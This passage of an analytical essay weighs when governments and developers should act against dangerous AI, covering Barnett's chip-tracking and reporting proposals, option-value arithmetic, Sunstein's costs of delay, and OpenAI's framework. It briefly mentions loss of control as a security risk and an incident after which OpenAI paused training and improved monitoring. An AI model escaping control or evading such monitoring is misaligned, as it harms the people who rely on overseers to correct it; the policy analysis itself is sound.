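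The estimates he cites for algorithmic progress show how uncertain the timing is. They imply that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 GPUs to train today. The time until one GPU could do the same training in the same number of days would be:

log(100,000) / log(3) ≈ 10.5 years

log(100,000) / log(60) ≈ 2.8 years

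Progress may not continue at either rate, and a limit on computing power would fail long before a single GPU was enough. But a government that planned for the slower rate could run out of time several years earlier than it expected.

Barnett therefore recommends acting before the signs are clear. Governments could track AI chips, build location reporting into new ones, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and require developers to report what their models can do. He says these measures would cost relatively little today and would not halt AI development. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

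His standard for success is demanding, since he wants every major power to be confident that the others are complying. He acknowledges that his proposals are less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty. For instance, a government that only wanted to slow development might still have useful options after several of these pathways had occurred.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a standard argument for caution before an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose value was uncertain. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once they've developed it. If they might learn more in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit, now usually called *option value*. This is true even for someone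 who doesn't mind taking risks, because the benefit comes from being able to use the new information.

Suppose a developer has a model that will produce a benefit of 100 with a probability of 90%, and an irreversible loss of 500 otherwise. The expected value of proceeding now is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40

The developer could instead wait and investigate, at a cost of 10. If the model is dangerous, the investigation reveals this with probability q, and the developer cancels the project. If it finds nothing, the developer proceeds. The expected value of waiting is:

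0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (1 − q) × (−500) − 10 = 30 + 50q

This is higher than 40 if q is above 0.2, so waiting is worthwhile if the investigation has more than a 20% chance of revealing a real danger. Waiting helps here only if the developer learns something, since a developer that waits and learns nothing loses 10.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

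| Change to the example | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|
| No change | q is above 20% |
| Waiting costs 40 instead of 10 | q is above 80% |
| The investigation wrongly condemns 10% of safe models | q is above 38% |
| Other developers would cause half of the loss anyway | q is above 40% |
| The chance of danger is 5% instead of 10% | q is above 40% |
| People can repair most of the damage, so the loss is 50 | Never |

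The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If people can repair most of the damage, it is better to proceed and fix whatever goes wrong than to wait. The row above it uses the probability that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider high enough to make loss of control a security priority. Nobody has a well-founded figure for this probability, so people can accept the argument and still disagree about whether to wait.

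The example also shows a difficulty for Barnett, because q may be low if nobody can see a point of no return in advance, and a low q weakens the case for waiting. But most of his proposals would preserve the ability to stop AI development later without delaying it, which should mean giving up less than waiting would. If keeping that ability meant giving up 2 in the example, it would be worth having as long as q was above 4%.

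Even an unreliable warning can justify a precaution that does little harm. But the ability to stop is useless if a government waits for a clear warning that never comes. It would have to be willing to act on a suspicion, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out that Astra was dangerous.

### The cost of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible harm, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he points out that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. Money spent on preventing one danger is no longer available for another, and people can die because of a delay. So people have to compare what they could permanently lose either way, not just show that one choice is irreversible.

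Delaying AI that could help develop a medicine might mean that some patients die who would otherwise have lived. Measures meant to preserve options can also be hard to undo. Governments that built a worldwide system for monitoring chips might be reluctant to give it up, even if the danger turned out to be small, and could use it for other purposes.

Waiting may still be justified despite these costs, because they may be much smaller than the harm it could prevent. In the example, they would raise the cost of waiting above 10, but waiting could still be worthwhile at any cost below 50 if the investigation were certain to reveal the danger. Above 50, waiting would not be worthwhile even with that certainty.

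A short delay with a definite purpose is easier to justify than an indefinite one. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A pause like this does little harm compared with a permanent loss, and staff can use the time to fix the flaw and improve their monitoring, so they are more likely to detect the next problem. Deciding how long to hold back a finished model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would be harder, because the harm from waiting grows with time and further tests may reveal less and less.

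A single developer also can't prevent a danger that its competitors go on to create. OpenAI's framework allows for this by saying that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Those conditions limit how far standards can fall in response to one release. But several companies could still lower their standards in response to one another, which is one reason Barnett wants governments to be able to restrain all of them together.
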